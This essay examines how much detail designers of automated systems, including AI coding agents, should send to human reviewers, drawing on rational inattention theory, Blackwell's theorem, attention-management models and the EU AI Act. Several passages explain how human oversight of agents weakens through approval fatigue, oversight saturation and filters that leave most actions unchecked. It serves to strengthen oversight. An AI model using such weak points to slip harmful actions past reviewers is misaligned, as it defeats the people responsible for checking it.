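# How much information to send to human reviewers of automated systems

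## The limited reviewer and the choices a designer can make

Human review is a safeguard in which a person, the reviewer, checks what an automated system produces and can approve, correct or block it. For example, a radiologist reads scans that a program has already scored, or a programmer approves the commands of an AI coding agent, which writes and runs software largely on its own. A case is one output or action that may come up for review, and escalation means sending a case to a human instead of letting the system decide it. The designer is whoever decides what information reaches the reviewer.

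Legislators and companies both rely heavily on human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written partly in response to such rules, defines oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

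A person can read only so much, and AI agents act faster than people can follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which the agents' volume of activity leaves human scrutiny with little substance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the agents' records as dense, long, rapidly generated and scattered across components that can change or disappear.

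Herbert Simon argued in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) traces the call for "intelligent information-filtering systems" to Simon. The question of how much to send a reviewer comes from that call, which rests on the idea that a recipient can do better with less information. Whether this holds for a reviewer depends on what the designer leaves out and why the reviewer falls short.

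### Which cases, how much detail, how many readers

A designer can make three separate decisions about the information reviewers receive, but people tend to conflate them when they talk about giving reviewers "more" or "less". A hospital example from Gaube and colleagues helps to distinguish them. An AI tool analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding.

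A designer can filter scans by sending a radiologist only some of them, such as those with a probability above 10%. Nobody checks the scans that are held back, so the tool's errors on them go uncorrected, however good the radiologist is.

The designer also chooses how much detail to send with each scan that goes to the radiologist. Under full disclosure, the designer passes on everything the tool has: the exact probability, the marked regions and the complete patient record. Under coarsening, the designer merges the probabilities into fewer categories, such as "high" and "low". Coarsening is one kind of garbling, which is the statistical term for any processing of a signal that uses no further information about the truth. Garbling can lose information but can never add any. For example, the label "high" is a garbling of the probability it is based on, but a new blood test is not, because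 it adds information about the patient.

The designer also chooses how many people read each scan. Two radiologists can split 100 scans, so that each reads 50, or both can read all 100. Splitting the scans halves each radiologist's workload compared with double reading. With double reading, the second radiologist may catch what the first missed, but this helps less if they tend to make errors on the same scans. Their errors are correlated if they occur on the same scans more often than independent errors would. The usual measure is a correlation, ρ, which is zero for independent errors and one if both radiologists miss exactly the same scans.

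These decisions are easy to confuse because they all draw on the same working hours. A designer who halves the number of cases can give each remaining case twice the time or a second reader. But a hospital that reads fewer scans in full runs different risks from one that reads every scan in summary, even if their radiologists have the same workload.

### How to tell whether review works

The main measure is the catch rate, the share of all harmful or wrong cases that the reviewer stops. The miss rate is the share that the reviewer doesn't stop. Harmful cases that never reach the reviewer count as misses, so the catch rate is the share of harmful cases that the designer sends multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer stops. If a filter passes on half of the harmful cases and the reviewer stops 90% of them, the catch rate is only 45%, even though the reviewer did well on the cases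 they read.

A reviewer who blocks everything has a catch rate of 100% but is useless, so the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly blocks, also matters. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. In signal detection, a framework from psychology, an observer looks for a signal in noise and can either miss it or report one that isn't there.

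The remaining measure is time per case, or more broadly the human work needed for a given level of safety. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison from READY, a study that made this work measurable. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

Approval rates are a poor measure of how carefully people review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 company announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Those users may be rubber-stamping, but a careful reviewer could have a similar approval rate. If 2% of the prompts were harmful, a flawless reviewer would approve the other 98%, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.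 Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires cases with known answers.

### What "limited" can mean

Everyone agrees that reviewers are limited, but there is much less agreement on what the limit is. At least four accounts are in use.

The most exact account is a fixed capacity. The economist Christopher Sims proposed it: Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people's actions can depend on their observations only through a channel of finite capacity, in the sense in which engineers speak of the capacity of a telephone line or a modem. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the theory that grew out of this idea, state the constraint compactly. Let x be the truth about a case and y the reviewer's decision. Then

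I(y; x) = H(x) − E[H(x | y)] ≤ κ

H(x) is the entropy of x, which measures how uncertain the truth is before the review. E[H(x | y)] is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the reviewer's decision. The difference between them, I(y; x), is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much the decision reveals about the truth. The constant κ is the upper limit on I(y; x).

Suppose that a case is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so that learning which it is provides one bit of information. A reviewer who is always right provides the whole bit, one who tosses a coin provides none, and one who is right 80% of the time, whether the case is harmful or harmless, provides about 0.28 bits. So if κ is 0.28 bits for such a case, extra material cannot raise the reviewer's accuracy above 80%. The reviewer can still choose where to use that capacity. In *Rational Inattention*,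 Sims (2006) emphasizes that people choose the nature of their uncertainty as well as its amount. For example, a reviewer might examine payments closely and approve changes to file names with little scrutiny.

Sims also distinguishes information that anyone can take in by paying attention from information that someone has to investigate to obtain. The formula does not cover the second kind, and the number of bits doesn't indicate how much effort the investigation takes. Finding out whether it is raining yields at most one bit, but someone has to step outside. The distinction matters for review. In a controlled study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the defects. Being able to read more might not have helped them.

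In a second account, the reviewer has no fixed ceiling on attention but weighs the benefit of attending to more against the effort. In the standard version, the reviewer chooses the decision rule with the highest expected value after subtracting λ·I(y; x), where λ is the penalty per bit. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets such a penalty as the value of a manager's attention for other tasks, which also fits a programmer who would rather keep working on the program. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that decisions follow the truth more closely when the stakes are higher or information takes less effort to process. Under a fixed ceiling, rewards can only move attention from one thing to another.

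Experiments that vary the reward for a correct answer can test this difference. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed several of them. In one, by Dean and Neligh, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. The reward for being right ranged from a 5% to a 95% chance of a cash prize. Participants answered correctly about 67% of the time at the lowest reward and 75% at the highest. If their capacity had been fixed, they should have reached 75% at every reward. Results from tasks with shapes and with counting also counted against a fixed capacity. Results from a task that asked people to judge an angle did not, possibly because trying harder does little for that kind of judgement. On this evidence, people's attention is usually better described as effort that they increase when the reward is higher than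 as a fixed capacity. Still, a nineteenfold rise in the reward raised accuracy by only eight percentage points, and judging coloured balls on a screen is very different from reading logs all day.

A third account is fatigue, in which the reviewer's ability depends on what the designer has already sent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard program that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. All five hundred draw on the same limited attention, so the routine escalations use up the attention that the dangerous action needed, and the policy with more oversight can have the worse outcome. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same decline in users who click "approve" all day and calls it "approval fatigue."

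There are numbers for this, though they come second-hand. According to Hyrax, human testers in an Anthropic comparison caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to support an automatic classifier that replaces most human approvals, and which blocked 937 of the same commands, so the company had an interest in the result. The decline looks like fatigue, but another figure in Hyrax's account complicates that reading: Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts to them. People who read plans with care and click through single commands may be rationing their attention, as the price account would predict, rather than running out of it. (A user may of course also reject a plan simply because it is not what she wanted.)

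The fourth account concerns judgement. A reviewer may have the time, the energy and the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Gaube and colleagues separate three steps: the relevant signs must be available, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Automation bias, an excessive trust in a machine's output, impairs both noticing and interpretation. Correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, impairs interpretation. For example, a reviewer may count a high risk score and an alarming written summary from the same model as two warnings. The standard theory of costly attention leaves out such mistakes because it assumes that people update their beliefs correctly on whatever they take in.

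These four assumptions lead to different advice. A reviewer who has a fixed capacity, shares the designer's aims and uses her capacity well loses nothing if the designer discloses everything, since she can ignore what she does not need. Blackwell's theorem is the general form of this argument. If attention takes effort that falls on the reviewer and not the designer, the reviewer may put in too little, and Lipnowski and colleagues show that even a well-meaning designer can then gain by withholding detail. Fatigue is a reason to send fewer cases. A reviewer who misreads evidence needs it in a different form, perhaps a coarser one, rather than fewer cases. Adding reviewers relieves a shortage of capacity but does much less to correct a misjudgement they all share.

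### An example with invented numbers

A small example makes it possible to compare such advice in figures. All of its numbers are invented. An AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor, which is a program that scores actions for risk, ranks the whole day's work from most to least suspicious. The ranking is good without being perfect:

| Actions sent, from the top of the ranking | Harmful actions among them |
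|---|---|
| 50 | 14 |
| 100 | 17 |
| 200 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 20 |

The last harmful action thus sits somewhere among the 800 that the monitor considers least risky.

One reviewer reads the actions the designer sends. If she gets up to 100 actions a day, she catches 80% of the harmful ones she reads. Above 100, her catch rate falls to 80% × 100/n for n actions, which is 64% at 125 actions a day. In effect, she has a fixed amount of attention each day and spreads it evenly over all the actions, regardless of their rank. The even spread is a substantial assumption, because a reviewer who could see the ranking and stopped after the first 100 actions would still catch 80% of the harmful actions she read.

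The loss of accuracy under this rule is also mild, because a reviewer who tires badly would lose accuracy faster than in proportion. The rule leaves out false alarms, and under it she is equally likely to detect any harmful action she reads. The designer controls n and can hire a second reviewer, whose errors may or may not fall on the same actions as the first reviewer's.

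## The case for showing reviewers everything

The simplest argument for full disclosure is that a reviewer can ignore whatever she doesn't need. If the reviewer in the invented example receives all 1,000 actions along with the monitor's ranking, she can read the top 100, stop there, and catch an average of 13.6 of the day's 20 harmful actions. She can also investigate further than a reviewer who receives only those 100. If the 40th action looks odd, she can look up what the agent did just before it, even if the monitor ranked that earlier step 700th.

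### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell gave this argument its general form in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and two years later, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. His theorem compares two signals about the same unknown truth, such as an exact risk score and the label "high" or "low". As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates it, one signal is a garbling of another if and only if every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the ungarbled one, whatever she believed beforehand and however she weighs different mistakes. (A Bayesian is someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.)

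Half of the theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Let σ(s | ω) be the probability that the detailed signal takes the value s when the truth is ω. Let γ(s′ | s) be the probability that the designer's processing turns s into the garbled value s′. This probability doesn't depend on ω, because a garbling uses no further information about the truth. The garbled signal therefore has the distribution

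σ′(s′ | ω) = Σₛ γ(s′ | s) σ(s | ω)

Now take any rule for acting on the garbled signal, and let α′(a | s′) be the probability that the rule leads to action a after s′. A reviewer who holds the detailed signal s can generate s′ herself, using the same probabilities γ, and then follow that rule. When the truth is ω, she chooses a with probability

Σₛ′ Σₛ α′(a | s′) γ(s′ | s) σ(s | ω) = Σₛ′ α′(a | s′) σ′(s′ | ω)

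The right-hand side is the probability that someone with only the garbled signal chooses a. Whatever the truth is, the two people choose each action with the same probability, so they get the same expected result. The reviewer with the detailed signal may also have a better rule available, so her best expected result is at least as good. When the garbled signal is a label, she can imitate the other person by working out which label the score would have received and acting on that.

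Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give the same argument in words in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* and point out that the converse is much harder to prove. The converse is that if one signal is not a garbling of another, it is the better of the two for some decision. So the theorem ranks a summary below the record it came from, but it doesn't rank two summaries of that record unless one is a garbling of the other.

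The theorem covers filtering, or withholding whole cases, as well as coarsening. Withholding a case is equivalent to replacing its record with a blank, and a reviewer who has the record can always ignore it.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the reviewer can turn s into s′ without spending any time, which is reasonable for a score and a label but not for a long log that she has to read before she can tell whether the label would be "high". It also assumes that she ignores information when doing so would help her. The reviewer in the example could imitate the reviewer with 100 actions by stopping at 100, but if she spreads her attention evenly over all 1,000, her catch rate falls to 8%, or 1.6 of the 20 harmful actions.

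The theorem also assumes that reviewers update correctly, because it compares the best possible use of each signal. A reviewer prone to correlation neglect, for instance, treats overlapping sources as independent and may do worse with two of them than with either one alone.

Finally, the theorem measures results by the reviewer's own standards, so it helps the designer only if the reviewer shares his aims. Suppose half of the escalated actions have a 30% risk of being harmful and the other half have a 90% risk. The designer wants the reviewer to block anything above 10%, but she finds blocking a nuisance and does it only above 50%. If she sees exact scores, she approves every action in the 30% group. If the designer merges both groups under a label that means 60%, she blocks them all. The designer then gets what he wanted, but the reviewer is worse off by her own standards, as the theorem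 implies.

When one of these assumptions fails, more detail might hurt. Whether it does depends on how reviewers respond to what they see.

### Measuring the reviewer instead of assuming she is ideal

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last revised August 2026) derives the best disclosure policy from a single measurable curve. In the paper's theory, an AI system gives each case a probability x, which for a reviewer would be the probability that the case is harmful. The probability is calibrated, so 70% of the cases scored at 70% are harmful. The reviewer sees x, gathers any further information she wants and classifies the case. The curve is V(x), the probability that she classifies it correctly. Her knowledge, biases and effort all affect V, but the designer doesn't need to separate their effects.

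Coarsening changes the x that the reviewer sees. Suppose that the system scores half of the cases at 30% and half at 70%. If the designer merges them under one label, a truthful label means 50%. The designer has then given up accuracies of V(0.3) and V(0.7) in exchange for V(0.5). Whether this is a good trade depends on the reviewer, as two invented ones show:

| Reviewer | V(0.3) | V(0.5) | V(0.7) | Accuracy with exact scores | Accuracy with one merged label |
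|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same effort on every case | 75% | 70% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Investigates only when the score gives no lead | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The steady reviewer combines the score with her own findings, so her accuracy falls by five percentage points when the designer hides it. The other reviewer follows any score that favors one answer, which makes her right 70% of the time. With the merged label, she has no such score to follow, so she investigates and her accuracy rises by ten points.

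For the steady reviewer V is convex: it curves upwards, so that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it. In symbols,

½V(0.3) + ½V(0.7) ≥ V(0.5)

Every coarsening replaces some spread of scores with their average. If V is convex everywhere, no such replacement can raise accuracy, so the designer should disclose the exact score on every case that goes to a reviewer. If V is concave (curves downwards) over some stretch, merging scores within that stretch raises accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues describe two reasons full disclosure may not be best. Reviewers may make less effort when scores are informative, in which case merging the middle scores can help. Or they may respond too little to extreme scores in particular, in which case merging the extremes can help.

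A Bayesian reviewer who makes a fixed effort and has independent information always has a convex V, since she can't gain by ignoring what the AI system provides. But V can still be convex when a reviewer falls well short of this ideal, so the case for detail can hold more widely than Blackwell's assumptions suggest. Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in a fact-checking experiment and found that it was approximately convex, even though participants trusted their own information too much.

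Their theory supports showing reviewers full detail more strongly than it supports sending them every case. A program that follows the score is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At a score of 95%, automatic blocking is right 95% of the time, so using a reviewer who is right only 88% of the time lowers accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that when V is convex but falls below this benchmark for some scores, the designer should automate those cases and disclose the exact score on the rest. A perfect Bayesian reviewer would never fall below the benchmark, because she would follow the score whenever she had nothing to add to it.

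This argument assumes that V doesn't change with the disclosure policy. A reviewer who learns that the risk is 70% must be equally accurate whether the score was exactly 70% or the designer merged equal numbers of cases at 50% and 90%. The wording of the signal must not affect her accuracy either. Agarwal and colleagues show that the assumption can hold even if reviewers adjust their effort to the score or weigh evidence wrongly in certain consistent ways. It generally fails when the reviewer's own information overlaps with the system's. In their extreme example, the reviewer knows everything that the system knows. If the system's score is 50%, she can only guess and is right half the time. If the designer merges equal numbers of cases scored at 0% and 100%, the label also means 50%, but she knows the answer to every case. Reviewers of AI agents often read the same logs that the monitor has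 scored, so some overlap is likely. Fatigue would also break the assumption, because V would fall as the designer sent more cases.

V(x) also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This is a poor fit for the invented agent, because a reviewer who approved all 1,000 actions would be right about 98% of them. A designer can use the method with a different objective, such as one that penalises misses more heavily, but the curve may then have a different shape.

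The theory also supports starting with full disclosure. A designer who shows exact scores can observe V at every score and, if the assumption holds, predict how any coarser policy would perform. Starting with only "high" and "low" lets the designer observe reviewers at just two average risks, which isn't enough to recover the rest of the curve.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

Every filter is itself an automated decision. If the designer in the example sends only the top 100 actions, the monitor in effect approves the other 900, including three harmful ones, without any human check. The reviewer's records will show that she catches 80% of the harmful actions she reads, but they won't include the three she never received.

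The designer could have someone audit a sample of the actions held back, but rare errors are hard to find this way. An auditor who never makes a mistake and reads 50 of the 900 at random has only about a 16% chance of seeing even one of the three. The same difficulty affects the automation that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, which needs calibrated scores. They note that a designer can recalibrate a system by comparing its scores with the truth on a sample of cases. But once people stop checking the cases on which the system is confident, nobody routinely learns the truth about those cases, so the system could become overconfident without anyone noticing. This is a strong argument for auditing filters but a weaker one for sending the reviewer every case, because she may not read the extra cases carefully enough to find what the filter missed.

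A designer may also not know which details matter. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, has an example that adapts easily to review. Suppose a case is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and two independent monitors are each right 75% of the time. A reviewer who sees only one verdict is right 75% of the time. A reviewer who sees both is right 90% of the time when they agree, which happens in 62.5% of cases. When they disagree, she can only guess. Her overall accuracy is still 75%, so a designer might drop the second monitor as useless.

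But the second monitor's verdict, which looked useless, becomes valuable if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. With one monitor, a verdict of "harmless" still leaves a 25% risk of harm, so the reviewer does best to block everything, which produces a false alarm in half of all cases. With two monitors, she does better to approve the cases that both label harmless. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 4, her average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.34.

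The lecture notes also include an exercise in which changing the right response to one of three possible situations reverses which of two signals is better. The same reversal could affect a company that changes its mind about whether its agent may delete old backups but still uses summaries written for the previous policy.

The summary that preserves the most information in bits can still lead to worse decisions. Rauh and colleagues construct an example with three possible states of the world, in one of which the decision makes no difference. One signal provides about 0.66 bits of information on the state and the other about 0.31, but the first leads to a worse expected result (3/8 against 1/2). Much of its information only helps identify the state in which the decision doesn't matter. A summary of an agent's work could fail in the same way if it described routine steps thoroughly and left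 out the one that mattered.

Accountability is a further reason to keep the whole record available. If a reviewer approves a harmful action labeled "low risk", an investigator can't tell from the label alone whether the monitor scored the action wrongly, the label hid a borderline score, or the reviewer overlooked something in plain view.

People other than the reviewer also need the record, for other purposes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer looking for a decline in the model's performance over many patients. They add compliance oversight, in which a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require the developer to retrain the model. The developer may need a record that is too long for the radiologist.

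### What the EU AI Act requires

European law takes up part of this case. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must supply it in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, they must be able to:

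- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

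The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what providers must tell deployers in a system's instructions for use, including the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, any information deployers need to interpret its output, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

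None of these rules apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

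The two articles give only limited support to the view that reviewers should see everything. Article 13 requires "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for the deployer about the system as a whole. Neither article requires anyone to send a reviewer every case or show her every detail of the cases she gets. Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, and too much detail could hinder them. A designer who showed a radiologist a clear label and let her open the full record might comply more easily than one who put the whole record on her screen.

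### Having access without having to read

The arguments for full disclosure mostly support giving the reviewer access to the record, not requiring her to read it. An investigator needs a complete record, whether or not the reviewer read all of it. Even Blackwell's proof requires only that she can consult the detailed signal when it would help. A designer can therefore show a short label first and let her open the exact score, the log and the unsent cases on request. This keeps most of the benefits of disclosure and avoids much of the reading.

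Giving reviewers access to everything does less to address the complaint about filters. If a reviewer can open all 1,000 actions but opens only 100, the other 900 go unreviewed, just as if the designer had withheld them. She can follow up a suspicion, which a strict filter would prevent, but only if something makes her suspicious, and an action with a reassuring label gives her little reason to look further. The designer's choice of what to show first therefore still largely determines what gets reviewed.

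Access also risks making the reviewer responsible for things she had no realistic chance of noticing. A company that gave her the complete log, for example, could blame her for missing a problem on line 4,000. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the power to prevent it.

Optional access works best if the reviewer opens the records the designer would want her to open. But she has to make the effort, while the harm from a missed error may fall mainly on other people. Giving her access to more records won't help if she opens too few.

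## The case for withholding detail from an inattentive reviewer

The designer can't make a reviewer concentrate, but he can choose what she sees. Economists call this attention management. They argue that a designer can sometimes improve a reviewer's decisions by withholding information, even when both want the same decisions.

### How a limit can redirect attention

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a designer and a reviewer who both want the decision to fit the truth. The designer first chooses what information to make available. The reviewer then absorbs all, some or none of it, with more effort needed to absorb more, and decides the case based on what she has absorbed. She subtracts her effort from the value of the decision, but the designer counts only the decision, much as a teacher cares about a student's exam results and not the hours of study behind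 them.

Suppose a reviewer could study either the safety of an agent's action or its style. Style is easier to check. The benefits of the two overlap, because badly written actions are often unsafe too. With invented numbers, her options might look like this:

| What she studies | Value to the decision | Effort | Value minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
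| Both | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The designer would prefer the reviewer to study both safety and style, but she will study only one. If everything is available, she studies style, and the decision is worth 3 to him. If he withholds the material on style, she studies safety, which is still worth her effort, and the decision is worth 5 to him.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full information is optimal for every set of available decisions and every way of valuing them if and only if the truth can take only two values, such as harmful and harmless. In that case, everything the reviewer learns moves her along a single scale between the two. Withholding information can stop her from moving further along it, but it can't redirect her to a more useful question because there is no other question.

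The word "issue" is therefore narrower here than in ordinary speech. Whether an action is harmful is one issue, but whether it is harmless, slightly harmful or very harmful is more than one, because the reviewer could focus on either distinction. For a single action that is either harmful or harmless, the theorem supports full disclosure, however the designer weighs misses against false alarms. Two such actions have four possible combinations, so a designer might gain by steering attention from one action to the other. The theorem shows only that withholding detail helps in some decisions with several issues, and the designer would still have to find out whether this decision is one of them.

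Courts face a similar choice when they exclude evidence. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Lester, Persico and Visschers. In it, a judge decides which evidence a jury may consider, and the jurors choose which of that evidence to examine. In some of the paper's examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

### Three possible truths

Lipnowski and colleagues (2022) work out the best policy when the truth θ is −1, 0 or 1. Their example is an exam whose answers are false, uncertain and true, but the same structure applies when a pharmacist reviews doses that a program proposes. Let θ be −1 if she should lower the dose, 0 if she should leave it alone and 1 if she should raise it. She chooses a correction a anywhere between −1 and 1, and the error is (a − θ)².

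Her belief ν is a list of three probabilities, one for each value of θ. If the three kinds of dose are equally common, she starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Her best correction is the average of θ under her belief. The effort of moving from her starting belief to a new one is κ times the squared distance between them, so κ measures how costly attention is. (This κ is a price, unlike the capacity limit that had the same symbol earlier.)

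She can always save effort by treating two labels as if they were the same. Suppose that one label leads to the belief ν and the correction a, and the other to ν′ and a′. Merging them in her mind raises her expected error in proportion to (a − a′)² and saves effort in proportion to κ‖ν − ν′‖², where ‖ν − ν′‖ is the distance between the beliefs. The factor of proportion is the same in both, so she keeps the labels apart only if

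|a − a′| ≥ √κ · ‖ν − ν′‖

Lipnowski and colleagues show that, for a policy without redundant labels, the designer only needs to check pairs of labels that are next to each other when ordered by the corrections they lead to. If every such pair passes, the reviewer will give the whole policy her full attention.

Under full disclosure, the label "lower" gives the belief (1, 0, 0) and "leave" gives (0, 1, 0). These beliefs are √2 apart and the correction differs by 1 between them, so the test becomes 1 ≥ √(2κ), which holds only if κ is at most 1/2. The beliefs for "lower" and "raise" are also √2 apart, but the correction differs by 2, so the reviewer thinks those two labels are worth telling apart as long as κ is at most 2.

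When κ is between 1/2 and 2, full disclosure works poorly. Suppose there are 300 doses, of which 100 are too high, 100 are right and 100 are too low. By her own standards, the pharmacist does best to form only two impressions, "probably lower" and "probably raise". Each covers 100 doses that need that correction and 50 that are already right. She corrects every dose by two-thirds of a unit, including the 100 she should have left alone, and the average squared error is 0.22.

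At κ = 0.74, the designer can halve that error. He labels the 100 right doses "leave", along with about 33 of the 200 wrong ones, drawn equally from both kinds. The pharmacist knows the policy, so she takes "leave" to mean a 75% chance that the dose is right. Her belief after "leave" is now 1.16 away from her belief after "lower" or "raise", instead of 1.41. This just passes the test, 1 ≥ 0.86 × 1.16, so she attends to all three labels. She corrects 167 doses exactly, does not change the 100 right ones, and leaves 33 wrong by one unit. The average squared error is 0.11.

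Lipnowski and colleagues call this policy downplaying. As κ rises, the designer has to downplay more, until he does better to exaggerate by giving right doses one of the extreme labels. Exaggerating causes more frequent errors than downplaying, but smaller ones. With equally common doses, the switch comes at a κ of about 0.86. Between 0.86 and 1.5, he should give every right dose the same extreme label, such as "raise", so that the pharmacist raises all the doses with that label by half a unit. Between 1.5 and 2, he should divide the right doses between "lower" and "raise". Above 2, no labels are worth her attention.

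At κ = 0.74, the improvement leaves the pharmacist worse off by her own standards, as her effort rises from 0.16 under full disclosure to 0.36 under downplaying. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which rules out a gain for her but not for the designer.

In this example, the designer must know which doses are wrong to produce the labels, so he could have the program correct them instead. He would also struggle to explain why he labelled the 33 patients' wrong doses "leave". The model is more plausible when the designer doesn't know the answers himself but controls the material from which a careful reader could work them out.

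### When the effort lies in reading the message

In the dose model, the reviewer's effort depends on how much she learns about the case. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, assume instead that it depends on how much of the designer's message she deciphers. If S is the truth, X the message and M what she takes in, her effort is proportional to

I(X; M) = I(S; M) + I(X; M | S)

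The first term on the right is what she learns about the truth. The second is attention that goes to variation in the message unrelated to the truth. Suppose half of all cases are harmful and a warning flag is right 80% of the time. Reading the flag accurately takes one bit of attention, but she learns only 0.28 bits about the case. The other 0.72 bits go to the flag's random errors. Random mislabelling, as in the dose example, is therefore less worthwhile when the effort lies in reading the message. Lipnowski and colleagues think Bloedel and Segal's assumption suits direct communication and their own suits the processing of available data. In review, the first might describe a short alert and the second a long log.

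In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Bloedel and Segal (2021) consider a reviewer with two options, such as approving and blocking, and call a case high-stakes when choosing correctly matters a lot. They find that a designer who shares the reviewer's aims should fully reveal the low-stakes cases and pool the medium-stakes cases with the high-stakes ones. The low-stakes cases matter least, but they are also the ones in which the right decision is least obvious. For the rest, the designer gives a definite recommendation, such as "clearly block". Bloedel reports in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that this policy makes the reviewer pay closer attention to medium-stakes cases and raises both her total attention and the quality of her decisions. She has more reason to look carefully at a medium-stakes case when it shares a label with high-stakes ones than when it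 has its own label.

The designer can't simplify further and send only "approve" or "block" for every case, because the reviewer would sometimes ignore the recommendation. Bloedel and Segal also find that disclosure should generally be more informative when attention takes more effort, which contradicts the common advice to send busy people less. They warn about designers who don't share the reviewer's aims. For example, a company that wanted approvals regardless of risk could gain by sending her distracting details.

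### Does attention respond to incentives?

These arguments all assume that reviewers can pay more attention when it is more worthwhile. Bloedel and Segal confirm that full disclosure is always best if the reviewer has a fixed capacity and shares the designer's aims.

This makes the experiments that Caplin and colleagues re-analysed matter in practice, because most of them gave evidence against a fixed capacity for attention. Caplin and colleagues tested whether participants could have earned more at one reward level by paying attention as they did at another, which could not happen if capacity were fixed.

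The size of the response varied greatly between tasks. When participants judged whether a display held 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher in the top quarter of rewards than in the bottom quarter. When the same participants judged the size of an angle, switching between rewards would have improved their results by at most about two points. In a task with shapes, accuracy rose from 63% at the lowest reward to 69% at the second highest, then slipped to 68% at the highest. Such a decline is also inconsistent with the theory of costly attention, though this one was small enough to be chance.

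In another task, which resembled review more closely, participants had to decide whether three or four of seven equations were correct. Raising the reward from a 5% to a 95% chance of a prize increased accuracy only from about 83% to 84%, and Caplin and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that participants' capacity was fixed. They suggest that participants had little room to improve because they already did so well at the low reward. A reviewer who misses most errors has more room to improve, but it isn't clear that effort would help her as much as it helps someone counting dots.

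These experiments varied the reward, not the amount of information. They support the assumption that attention can respond to reward, at least in some tasks, but they don't show that anyone decided better because a designer withheld information.

### Advice that replaces the reviewer's own checks

So far, the reviewer has learned only from what the designer provides. In practice she can also open files, run tests or ask questions, and a score or summary may lead her to do less of this. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse a person who receives AI advice without effort and then decides how much to investigate. She again weighs her effort against the value of a better decision, but Chen and colleagues examine only how the advice affects her decision.

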